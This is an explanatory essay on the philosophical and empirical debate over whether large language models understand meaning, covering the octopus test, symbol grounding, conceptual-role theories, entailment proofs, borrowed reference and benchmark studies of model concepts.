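# Do large language models understand? The debate over meaning in language models

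## The octopus test and the argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns, from an enormous body of text, to predict the next word or piece of a word. During training, the network predicts how a passage continues, and the training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. Developers usually train the model further before releasing it as a chatbot. These systems write so fluently that many people describe them as understanding language, and since 2020 linguists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued over whether those people are right.

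The dispute in its present form began with *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 position paper by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language has, in principle, no way to learn its meaning. The paper won an award at that year's main computational linguistics conference.

The octopus test builds on two older thought experiments. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English instructions for matching the symbols by their shapes. The answers he passes out are as good as a native speaker's, yet he knows no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that the man in the room lacks, so running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. A common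 reply is that the whole room understands even if the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions, do all the work in his head and still not know what any symbol meant.

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols could get their meaning from anything except other meaningless symbols, and compared the difficulty to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle's criticism also covers neural networks, while Harnad's was aimed only at programs that manipulate explicit symbols by rule. Harnad hoped that combining such programs with neural networks would solve the problem. Bender and Koller ask Harnad's question about neural networks themselves.

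Bender and Koller also differ from Searle in a way that matters more for the later debate. Searle accepts that the room behaves perfectly but denies that understanding follows. Bender and Koller hold that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test of behaviour because it cannot connect its utterances to the world, so their argument is partly a prediction.

### Form, meaning and intent

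Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, the thing a speaker wants to convey or bring about by using e. Understanding means recovering i from e. A listener understands "Open the window!" when they work out that the speaker wants a certain window in their shared world to be open. That world can also be abstract, such as a computer's file system, or purely hypothetical.

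Linguists separate intent from conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across all its uses. Bender and Koller represent conventional meaning as a relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression e with a standing meaning s. They don't commit to a theory of what s is, and require only that it have an interpretation, such as a way of testing whether it is true in a model of the world. A listener gets from e to s by knowing the language, and from s to the speaker's intent i by guessing at the speaker's state of mind and situation. In one of their examples, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon". A listener who knows English must still work out that the photographer wants a hand inside the coat flap.

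M relates linguistic expressions to speakers' communicative intents, and C relates them to their standing meanings. Both intents and standing meanings lie outside language. A body of text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that it does not carry enough signal for a model to learn either relation.

The argument depends largely on its definition of meaning. If meaning is a link between language and something outside it, and the training data contain no such link, it nearly follows that text alone cannot teach meaning. Philosophers who locate a concept's meaning in its connections to other concepts, its conceptual role, will reject this definition. Bender and Koller expected this objection and replied that a purely internal structure, however deep, leaves out the core function of language, which is to convey intents. They use the octopus test to answer critics who accept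 the definition but still wonder what practical difference the missing link would make.

### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph over an undersea cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who has never seen either island, taps the cable. O knows no English at first but is very good at spotting statistical patterns. Over time he learns to predict how B will respond to A, and notices that certain words turn up in similar contexts. But he still could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. One day O, feeling lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

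Testing whether A notices the substitution is a weak version of the Turing test, because A has no reason to be suspicious. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine can count as thinking if a human judge cannot tell it from a person in written conversation.

At first A sends the usual small talk, and O can probably reply well enough, because evening chat like this is mostly social and the replies only need to be coherent. Bender and Koller readily accept that fluent conversation is possible without meaning, so fluency is poor evidence of it.

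Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed building instructions, and asks how it worked for B and what could be improved. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and cannot build the catapult. He remembers that B used to answer messages about ropes and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that. A may well be satisfied. People who produce English sentences normally intend something by them, so A assumes an intent behind the reply and supplies its apparent meaning herself.

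Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O remembers no reply that fits. Bender and Koller write that the task requires an accurate mapping between words and real things, "as well as reasoning and creative thinking". O has no such mapping, so he would fail the test here if A survived long enough to notice.

The words about reasoning weaken the example. O might fail because he cannot connect "stick" to sticks, but he might also fail because he reasons badly, or because he has overheard only two people's telegrams and they never discussed weapons. An LLM's training text discusses weapons and bears at length. A also needs only words from O, and the example depends on the assumption that giving good advice in words requires connecting them to objects.

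Bender and Koller argue that however long O listens, he will not have heard enough, because people constantly form new intents about a changing world and he would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. This is a good argument against a learner that memorises, but it is weaker against one that generalises, and they allow O some ability to generalise when he groups words by their contexts.

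In December 2019, Bender and Koller tried the bear scenario from their octopus test on GPT-2, an LLM that OpenAI had released that year. It replied "You're not going to get away with this!" to a plain cry for help. They then wrote a longer prompt in which a survivalist is about to give advice, and printed the first five continuations. The advice included punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, and placing the sticks over one's head to reach "a state of near perfect awareness". When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the advice was to hug the bear and die. GPT-2 had evidently learned which words tend to appear with "bear" and "sticks", but Bender and Koller thought its advice was useless because it did not know what the words meant.

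Bender and Koller also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals". It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They wrote that this sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", but later models do such sums easily.

### Two narrower tests and the limits of the claim

Because the bear mixes meaning with ingenuity, Bender and Koller added two tests that isolate the meaning relation.

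One test concerns Java, a programming language. The meaning of a Java program can be taken as the function from its inputs to its outputs. Suppose a language model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, but never sees a compiler or sample inputs and outputs for any program. It must then execute a program. In the other test, a model receives large amounts of English text and many photographs, with nothing to connect the two. It must then answer a question about a particular photograph, "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?"

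They call both tests ridiculous and patently unfair, and their point is that the data lacks the information the tests require. A system that had learned what Java means could run Java, but nothing in the data shows what running it would do. They think children need the same kind of link, because children do not seem to learn a language from exposure alone. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German, and English-learning infants learned Mandarin sound distinctions from a live speaker but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers learn a word most readily when they and an adult are attending to the same object.

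Bender and Koller's claim is narrower than its reputation suggests. It applies only to language models, which they define as systems trained only to predict strings. They exempt models that train on reading-comprehension questions or on sentence pairs with a label such as "entailed" (the second sentence must be true if the first is), because the labels add information about semantic relations. They also exempt models trained on text paired with images, or on records of interaction that show whether an utterance succeeded. They grant that BERT, a Google model of the time, had "probably learned something about meaning", though they cite evidence that it passed some tests of reasoning by exploiting accidental cues in the data.

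Most LLMs in public use are trained further after learning to predict text, so the strict thesis applies only to the first stage of their training. The octopus test does not settle whether the later stages supply enough of the missing link between text and meaning.

Two of their concessions raise doubts about the thesis even for the cases it is meant to cover. They write that if programs that learned to translate from unpaired texts in two languages ever matched ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation turns out not to require understanding. They also concede that the Java on GitHub contains unit tests, short pieces of code in which programmers state what a program should return for a given input. They reply that a learner could use these only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, and that it would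 then have partial grounding in addition to form. But unit tests are also text, so a model that predicts text has to predict them too.

### A proof about code

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines what a perfect learner with unlimited data could learn from assertions in code. A typical unit test contains one, for example `x = 3; assert x == 3`. Because programmers mostly write assertions that hold, a large body of code provides indirect evidence about what its expressions mean.

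They consider formal languages in which every valid expression has a value in its context, which is the text to its left and right. In a language of sums, for example, "2+6" has the value 8. The learner never sees these values, but it can query an assertion oracle, an idealised source of true assertions. Given two expressions and a context, the oracle returns 1 if they have the same value there and 0 if not. Real code provides far less information, so the oracle sets an upper bound on what assertions can teach.

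Understanding, in this setting, means emulation. A program called the emulator takes an expression, makes any finite number of queries to the oracle, and outputs a representation of the expression. A comparison program, with no access to the oracle, then takes a context and the representations of two expressions, and decides whether the expressions have the same value in that context. A class of languages is emulatable if one pair of such programs always gives the right answer for every language in the class.

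This is possible for some languages. Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if an expression has the same value wherever it validly occurs. The emulator can go through all possible strings in a fixed order, ask the oracle whether each one equals the given expression, stop at the first match and output that string's position in the list. The search always ends, because the expression itself is on the list. Two expressions get the same position exactly when they have the same value. If "8" is the first string on the list with the value eight, then "2+6" and "4+4" both get the position of "8". Since values don't depend on context, the comparison program only has to check whether two positions match.

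This result supports the case for learning from text, but only in a limited way. The learner can work out which expressions are equal, but a position on a list does not connect "8" to the number eight. Merrill and colleagues accept that an ungrounded system cannot, in a direct sense, identify objects in the world. Their theorems address the 2020 paper's stronger claim that such a system cannot even emulate understanding.

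Most languages are not transparent. A variable in a program can change its value from one place to another, and the pronoun "it" can change what it refers to. The argument for this case uses a family of languages based on the programming language Python, with one member for each value of a hidden number M, which may be any natural number or infinity. Each program defines a function `leq()` that returns whether some written-out number n is less than M, then prints either `leq()` or `True`. The learner knows the family but not M, and has to represent `leq()` and `True` so that the comparison program can decide, for every n, whether they are equal.

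Suppose M is infinite. Every n is less than M, so the oracle always reports that `leq()` equals `True`. The emulator must stop eventually, so there is a largest n that it has tried, say 1,000. Now take the language in which M is 1,001. The oracle gives the same answers for every n up to 1,000, so the emulator produces the same representations. But at n = 1,001, `leq()` is true in the infinite language and false in the other. The comparison program receives identical inputs for both languages, so it gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one of them. Trying more numbers does not help, because there is always a possible M larger than the last number tried.

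Anyone who knows M can easily run all of these programs, and Merrill and colleagues liken M to a cryptographic key. They also note that if n has an upper limit, the learner can quickly find what it needs with a search that halves the range at each step. With a limit of a million, this would take about twenty queries. The theorem also probably does not isolate grounding, because a learner who could run these programs but saw only the printed "True" or "False" would have the same finite evidence and the same uncertainty about M. The impossibility comes at least as much from requiring perfect answers over an unlimited range as from the lack of grounding.

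Merrill and colleagues say outright that they prove nothing about natural languages. They do sketch an English version of the construction ("There is a number", followed by a claim about "it"), and they expect the complexity of real languages to make the learner's task harder, if anything. But in their model the value of an expression depends only on the surrounding text, while the truth of an English sentence often depends on the state of the world. Their definition of emulation also allows no errors, a standard that no human speaker meets, and they leave a probabilistic version to later work.

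### The stochastic parrot

Most people know this position by the phrase "stochastic parrots", from the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. In it, Bender, Gebru and colleagues wrote mainly about the problems with ever larger models, including energy use and training data that overrepresent dominant viewpoints. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability and "without any reference to meaning". They also worried that readers, as in the catapult stage of the octopus test, take fluent text to express somebody's intent, although nobody is accountable for what a language model writes.

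The phrase has since come to cover more claims. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates at least seven. One is that LLMs merely record how often one word follows another, which the essay treats as refuted. Another is that reasoning requires a speaker who can answer to others for what they say, which no engineering result could refute. A reader commented that the list omits the connection between words and things in the world. The coconut and the bear were meant to support the claim about that connection, so someone could refute most of the claims now attached to the phrase without affecting the 2020 argument.

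Bender still held to that argument in a March 2025 debate with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, which the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) summarises. Bender maintained that LLMs train only on the form of words, that a chatbot makes sense to its users only because they are making sense of it, and that anyone who claims otherwise must provide extraordinary evidence and open the relevant data to inspection. Bubeck thought that understanding could be judged only by interacting with a system and probing how deep its understanding goes.

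By June 2026 Bender was also correcting how people use the phrase, telling IEEE Spectrum that it was never a label for all AI, only for LLMs that generate synthetic text, according to a summary by AInauten News, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"* (2026). The commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* would narrow it further, to LLMs trained only on prediction. In that reader's view, it stops being correct to say that a model only predicts likely text once developers train it further. Bender and Koller had limited their own thesis in much the same way.

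## Theories on which text can carry meaning

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, start from a different theory of meaning from Bender and Koller's and conclude that LLMs probably already have part of what makes human words meaningful. Steven Piantadosi is a psychologist, and Felix Hill was a researcher at the AI company DeepMind. Their argument runs as follows:

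1. Reference, the relation between a word and the thing it picks out, does not fix what the word means.
2. Much of a word's meaning comes from its conceptual role, its connections to other concepts.
3. People's concepts shaped the text they wrote, so text carries traces of those connections.
4. What a model means therefore depends on how its internal states relate to one another. Its training data and training objective cannot settle the matter.

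### Stamps and forces

The case against equating meaning with reference relies on examples. "Justice" means something, although there is no object to point to. People understand the phrase "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine can exist. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once used both names without knowing this, so the names must differ in something other than what they refer to.

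Piantadosi and Hill's longest example is the postage stamp. Everyone can picture a typical stamp, but a country could make stamps out of glass, make them too small to see, or sell stamps that exist only online. Intelligent ants might use a scent as a stamp. Nobody considered all these cases when learning the term, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that its referents cannot fix its meaning. The stamps all play the same role, in which someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The term's meaning depends on the concepts of payment, letter and delivery, and changes when they do. For example, when credit cards became a way to pay, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

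These examples show that meaning involves more than reference, but they weaken Bender and Koller's argument less than they seem to. A defender of reference can say that knowing what "postage stamp" means is having a rule that sorts anything, even things nobody has imagined yet, into stamps and non-stamps. Bender and Koller also let the speaker's world be abstract or hypothetical, so their account of meaning isn't limited to physical objects and can include justice and impossible machines. The examples are a stronger objection to the coconut part of the octopus test, because an octopus that cannot pick out a coconut lacks one part of the word's meaning but may still have others.

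Piantadosi and Hill borrow an example from the philosopher Ned Block to show how a conceptual role could supply meaning. The equation f = ma (force equals mass times acceleration) does not quite define any of its three terms, but it states how they depend on each other. Most people who use it can say little about what force or mass ultimately is, yet their thoughts about it are not meaningless. Similarly, a model that has learned that people put stamps on letters to have them delivered has acquired part of the conceptual role of "stamp".

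Piantadosi and Hill argue that LLMs have part of human meaning, but not all of it. They treat reference as an optional aspect of a concept's role that, like colour, matters for some concepts and not for others. They say LLMs do not know the goals and desires behind people's choice of words, and cannot simulate how their own behaviour would change a situation. They think perception and agency similar to ours might produce the richest understanding in machines.

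### Traces of entailment in text

Piantadosi and Hill rely partly on analogies to argue that text carries traces of conceptual roles. One can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement because gravity produced that movement. One can also sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system by tracking a single quantity over time, and they suggest that text is a similarly limited record of how people use concepts. These analogies make it plausible that a learner could recover concepts from text, but they don't show that text preserves enough information to do so.

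In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) make the idea precise for one relation, entailment, in which the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another. Their ideal language model gives the exact probability of every text but has no access to the situation the writer had in mind. They ask whether these probabilities alone are enough to determine which sentences entail which others.

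They begin with a very simple speaker, who repeatedly picks a sentence at random from all those that are true in the situation, with repeats allowed, until the choice falls on a mark that ends the text. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. Then x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx). If y is true whenever x is, a speaker who has just said x is as likely to say y as to repeat x. If y is false in some situation where x is true, the speaker can repeat x there but cannot say y, so p(xy) is lower than p(xx).

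Suppose John has 0, 1, 2 or 3 cats, each with probability 1/4. Sentence A is "John has at least one cat" and sentence B is "John has at least two cats". The end mark always counts as true. If John has no cats, the speaker can only end the text. If he has one, the speaker chooses A or the end mark, each with probability 1/2. If he has two or three, the speaker chooses A, B or the end mark, each with probability 1/3.

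The test of whether B entails A is whether p(BA) equals p(BB). Both texts are possible only if John has two or three cats, and each then has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. So p(BA) = p(BB) = 1/4 × (1/9 + 1/9) = 1/18, and B entails A. To test whether A entails B, we compare p(AB) with p(AA). p(AB) is also 1/18, but p(AA) is larger because the speaker can also say A twice when John has one cat, with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. This gives p(AA) = 1/4 × (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/9) = 17/144, about twice p(AB), so A does not entail B. This calculation uses the number of cats, but a learner who knew only the four probabilities would reach the same conclusions.

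Real speakers do not choose true sentences at random. A second theorem covers speakers who weigh how much a sentence would tell the listener against the cost of saying it, such as its length. For these speakers, the test for whether x entails y is

p(xy) / p(x end) = p(yy) / p(y end),

where "end" is the end mark. Each side compares the probability of saying y with the probability of stopping. Saying y a second time tells the listener nothing, so only its cost counts. If x entails y, then y tells the listener nothing after x either, and the two ratios are equal.

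According to the theorem, only entailment produces this equality, but that claim turned out to be too strong. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) report, as an erratum, that a pair can also pass the test if y nearly contradicts x. This can happen because the test compares averages over situations. Speakers avoid y where it is false and favour it where it is true and informative, and these two effects can cancel out.

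Both theorems assume exact probabilities. Merrill and colleagues estimated in 2022 that testing pairs of four-word sentences by counting sentences in a corpus would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the amount in the training data of OpenAI's GPT-3. Pairs of ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷, because each extra word multiplies the requirement by about 21. A language model can generalise to sentences it has never seen, so it might need far fewer. But Merrill and colleagues doubted that the models of the time would pass the test, because it uses p(yy), the probability that the sentence y appears twice in a row. People so rarely repeat a sentence this way that training does little to improve a model's estimate of that probability.

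In 2024, Merrill and colleagues ran the test on real models, from GPT-2 to the largest Llama 2, using several standard collections of sentence pairs. The models' probabilities predicted entailment better than chance and better than a baseline that used only sentence length. Models that predicted text more accurately generally scored higher. But the test worked in reverse. In theory, an entailed sentence should be an unlikely continuation because it adds nothing, whereas the models gave entailed sentences relatively high probabilities. Only some specially constructed pairs, such as those in which entailment depended on "and" and "or", followed the predicted direction.

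The likely reason is that people are more redundant than the theory allows. In books, Wikipedia articles, news and reviews, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five before them. By a conservative estimate, speakers who behaved as the theory assumes would produce at most about one such sentence in 100,000. People repeat themselves for emphasis, as when a Yelp reviewer complains of a lemon in a beer and adds "Not an orange- a lemon." They also summarize and state the conclusions of their arguments. Merrill and colleagues extended the theory to speakers who repeat themselves in case the listener missed something, but this did not explain the reversal. Modeling speakers who explain first and then state a conclusion might explain it, but does not yet explain the exceptions.

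A test that works only with its sign reversed does not confirm the theory behind it. The result does show that the models' probabilities are sensitive to something correlated with entailment. This may partly be shared vocabulary, since a sentence that follows from another often reuses its words.

### Does the web need an anchor?

Even a model that captured every entailment would represent only how sentences relate to one another. The equation f = ma has the same form as V = IR, which relates voltage, current and resistance, so a learner who saw only this form could not tell whether it described forces or circuits. More text would rule out some interpretations, but only by adding more relations between words.

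*The Vector Grounding Problem*, by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, accepts this objection. In their view, conceptual role can fully account for words such as "and", whose meaning arguably consists of the inferences they permit, but not for words about things in the world. Piantadosi and Hill would reply that people meant something by "water" long before they knew that it was H₂O, and that the octopus is in a similar position with "coconut". But those people drank water and could point to it, while the octopus has had no such contact with coconuts. Piantadosi and Hill's paper also contains a more promising reply, that if a model already has the right web of relations, a few links to the world may be enough to fix the rest. They cite a study in which a few examples let LLMs match colour words to real colours.

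Coelho Mollo and Millière try to explain how a model's internal states connect to the world by looking at how the model acquired them. On the theory of representation they use, a state represents a feature of the world if it carries information about that feature, the system uses it to carry that information, and selection or learning preserved it because it did so. Such a state has a function even when it fails to perform it, just as a heart's function is to pump blood even when it stops. This is why an internal state can misrepresent the world.

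LLMs get information about the world indirectly, through the people who wrote their training text. Most people learn about enriched uranium in the same way, and the term still refers to it when they use it. It is harder to explain how a system trained to predict words could have states whose function concerns anything except words. Coelho Mollo and Millière mainly point to later training, in which people rank a model's answers. If the rankings reward factual accuracy, training strengthens the states that help the model get facts right, and those states acquire the function of tracking facts. They also argue, more cautiously, that training on prediction alone can give states such a function in limited domains, because a model can sometimes predict a text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation behind it than by memorising wordings.

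The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that most of a model's ability comes from the earlier stage of training, so it would be odd if a relatively marginal later procedure determined whether meaning is present. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that ability and meaning are separate, since simple organisms have meaningful internal states and a system could produce impressive output without having such states. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) make the related point that models without this later training also produce text that seems meaningful. The argument from prediction alone is a reply to them only in the domains where it holds. Another difficulty is that the human judges who provide the rankings reward what they believe to be true, so training may select states that track the judges' opinions instead of the facts.

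The appeal to history also conflicts with Piantadosi and Hill's theory. If a network's random starting values happened to match those of a trained LLM exactly, the two networks would give the same answers and have the same internal relations, so by Piantadosi and Hill's standard their states should mean the same things. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained network's states would mean nothing, because they have no history. Neither testing the networks' behaviour nor examining their internal states could decide between these views. Coelho Mollo and Millière also do not claim that a model with meaningful states understands anything.

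### Borrowed reference and missing intentions

The words a language model produces may inherit their reference from earlier speakers and writers. On an influential view in the philosophy of language, a speaker can refer to a person they know almost nothing about, because the name reached them through a chain of earlier speakers. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) discusses a version of this argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen.

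In Mandelkern and Linzen's example, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She has never heard of Peano, and the claim is false, since the proof was Gödel's. But when she repeats it to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, so she has referred to him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that an LLM can refer in the same way. In training, it receives "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of meaningful use".

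Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a reference requires an intention to borrow it. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this reply. They think any such intention must be very slight, perhaps an unconscious intention to speak as the community does, and they see no clear argument that LLMs cannot have it.

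Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention of this kind leaves too many meanings possible. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see what it is and naturally take her to mean the cricket bat, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge what she said to be false. If so, her intention made "bat" mean the animal, despite the obvious interpretation. They argue that the meaning of pronouns and words like "tall" also depends on the speaker's intention, and they extend this to all language because any string of marks could have had countless other meanings.

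The intentions they require need not be conscious. Sita's intention can consist in her thought about an animal causing her words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that LLMs lack even this. An LLM breaks text into pieces that often do not match units of meaning, and it encodes "bat" the same way whether the word refers to the animal or to the equipment. Training teaches it only to predict pieces of text, and it usually chooses the next piece partly at random.

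The point about "bat" holds for the code that enters the network but not for what the network does with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that training encourages a model to represent words in ways that depend on context, so its internal state for "bat" can be different after a sentence about cricket than after one about caves. The argument from training is also the kind of inference that Piantadosi and Hill reject. They think LLMs probably do an implicit form of planning as they produce text. If an intention is an internal state that causes the right words, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggest, researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether it has intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from text the two of them consider meaningless.

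### Names that nobody has used before

A photocopy of a Shakespeare biography is about Shakespeare, even though the photocopier intends nothing. Lederman and Mahowald ask whether LLM text could also derive its meaning from earlier text, even though much of it is new. They imagine a program that replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with "Plato". The new sentence is false but meaningful, even if nobody has written it before. They propose that new text inherits meaning if its words come from meaningful text and the process that produces it reliably preserves intelligibility. LLMs seem to qualify, since a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. Wind that happened to blow sand into the shape of a sentence would not qualify. The sentence about Sita's bat is a hard case, because a new sentence has no original author whose intention could settle which kind of bat it is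 about.

Lederman and Mahowald raise a different problem themselves. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. If so, the name cannot have inherited this reference from the training text, because nobody there uses it for him. In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, so even the things named are new.

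A defender of the photocopier view could look for the missing intention in the people around the model. Lederman and Mahowald find a difficulty with each candidate:

- The people who rank answers in later training cannot be essential, because models without that training could probably do the task too.
- The developers may have built the model only to measure the probabilities of sentences, and it would be odd if its output were meaningless for that reason.
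- The user may not exist, since a random process could produce the same prompt by chance.
- Readers are the most promising candidate, but they can find meaning in almost anything. If a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on the night before a rainy day, people could learn the next day's weather from it, though the frog would not be using the English word.

The defender can also deny that the new name refers to anyone, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for this option. The example is open to doubt because much of the description also fits Saint-Just, who served on the Committee too and died with Robespierre. Whether "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre may depend on whether the model had already selected him when it began to write.

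If LLMs have intentions, they can introduce names as people do, which solves the problem. Lederman and Mahowald point out that one established theory, interpretationism, makes it easy to accept that LLMs have intentions. It holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well, which means accurately, across many situations and without much calculation. Suppose someone tells an LLM that Lu is a professor of French history, and it then says that Lu teaches students and reads French. We can predict these answers much more easily by supposing that the model believes what it was told than by tracing billions of numbers. Interpretationism requires only this pattern of behaviour, not the particular internal states corresponding to word meanings that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require. On many philosophical views, including this one, spiders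 and fish also have beliefs, so attributing intentions to an LLM implies little about how intelligent it is.

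## What experiments on language models show

To test whether LLMs understand, researchers need some idea of what understanding is. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) take theirs from cognitive science in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, a survey that describes two camps. One holds that LLMs already understand language and reason in a general way, though not yet as well as people. The other, which includes Bender and Koller, denies this on the grounds that LLMs have no experience or mental models of the world.

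Mitchell and Krakauer think that people understand through concepts, which are mental models of categories, situations, events and oneself. These models include knowledge of causes and make clear what depends on what. They need little data and are as simple as possible. In astronomy, for example, Ptolemy predicted the planets' positions with circles upon circles, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton explained the motion with a single law of gravity.

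They put three questions about LLMs:

1. Is it a category mistake to speak of understanding in a system that links words only to other words?
2. If not, do LLMs form something like human concepts, and do larger models form better ones?
3. If they form no such concepts, could an enormous system of correlations do the same work, and would it still make sense to call those correlations shortcuts?

Experiments cannot do much about the first question, which depends on what one means by meaning. They can help with the other two.

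### Tests made for people

Mitchell and Krakauer warn that a test that works for people may give misleading results for LLMs. Their example is the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item gives an argument and two statements, and the task is to pick the statement that fits the argument. One argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, because someone who steals a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The statements are "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". The first is correct, because the car thief is relevant to the argument only if stealing a car is a felony.

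BERT scored almost as well as people. Researchers then found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the correct answer. When they changed the data so that these words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to roughly chance. This is called shortcut learning, which means succeeding on a test by using accidental patterns in its data.

Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that larger models can use correlations too subtle for anyone to notice, and that every test may contain some. If this suspicion were enough to dismiss every good score, no result could count in an LLM's favour. The suspicion is more useful as a reason to run controls like the one on BERT, which removed the cue but kept the task.

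A model's failure on a test can also mislead researchers about its abilities. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) discuss tests of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In one test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that this person would expect chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often failed to recognise that the person could see the popcorn. This suggested that it had memorised a familiar story. But other researchers later found that many such errors disappeared when the prompt explained what a transparent bag lets a person see. In those cases, the models had trouble with transparent bags but could keep track of the person's belief once they had that information.

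### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) try to specify when a test made for people is valid for an LLM. Exams work because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

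"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" represents an interpretation of a concept as a function f, which marks each possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*. A set of questions S is a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with f\* on S agrees with it everywhere. An LLM has "potemkin understanding" if its interpretation agrees with f\* on a keystone but not everywhere. The name comes from the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

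The experiment used definitions as keystones. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to judge whether an example fitted each concept, produce an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote lines that did not rhyme, and afterwards seemed to recognise that they did not.

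After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They also misjudged a little over a quarter of the examples, which is reported as 55% because the scale sets guessing at 100%.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, separately, to say which it was. On a scale from 0 (always consistent) to 1 (no better than chance), GPT-4o scored 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. They conclude that the models' concepts are incoherent. This conclusion fits GPT-4o better than DeepSeek-R1, which was nearly always consistent but still failed 39% of the production tasks. DeepSeek-R1 may have had stable misconceptions, or it may have had trouble meeting the tasks' constraints.

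Mancoridis and colleagues also assume that a person who can define a concept can use it. They support this with examples of mistakes they think no competent person would make, rather than by giving people the same tasks and comparing scores. But many students can define a Shakespearean sonnet and still write a line that does not scan.

Nobody seems to have published results on this benchmark for newer models. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) measures a related gap, between judging whether an answer is acceptable and listing the acceptable answers. On algorithmic problems, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging. GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing, and Opus 4.8 only 0.08 lower. On code, though, both models had a large gap. Both ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the results are only weak evidence of how large the gap is when models reason before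 they answer.

*TempoBench* (2025) is more directly relevant to Mitchell and Krakauer's emphasis on causes. It compares how well models apply a system's rules step by step with how well they identify what caused an outcome. Leading models got between 75% and 96% of the steps right when applying the rules. When identifying causes, models without extended reasoning found about 94% of the real ones, but about half of what they named was irrelevant. Models with extended reasoning named fewer irrelevant conditions but missed almost half of the real causes.

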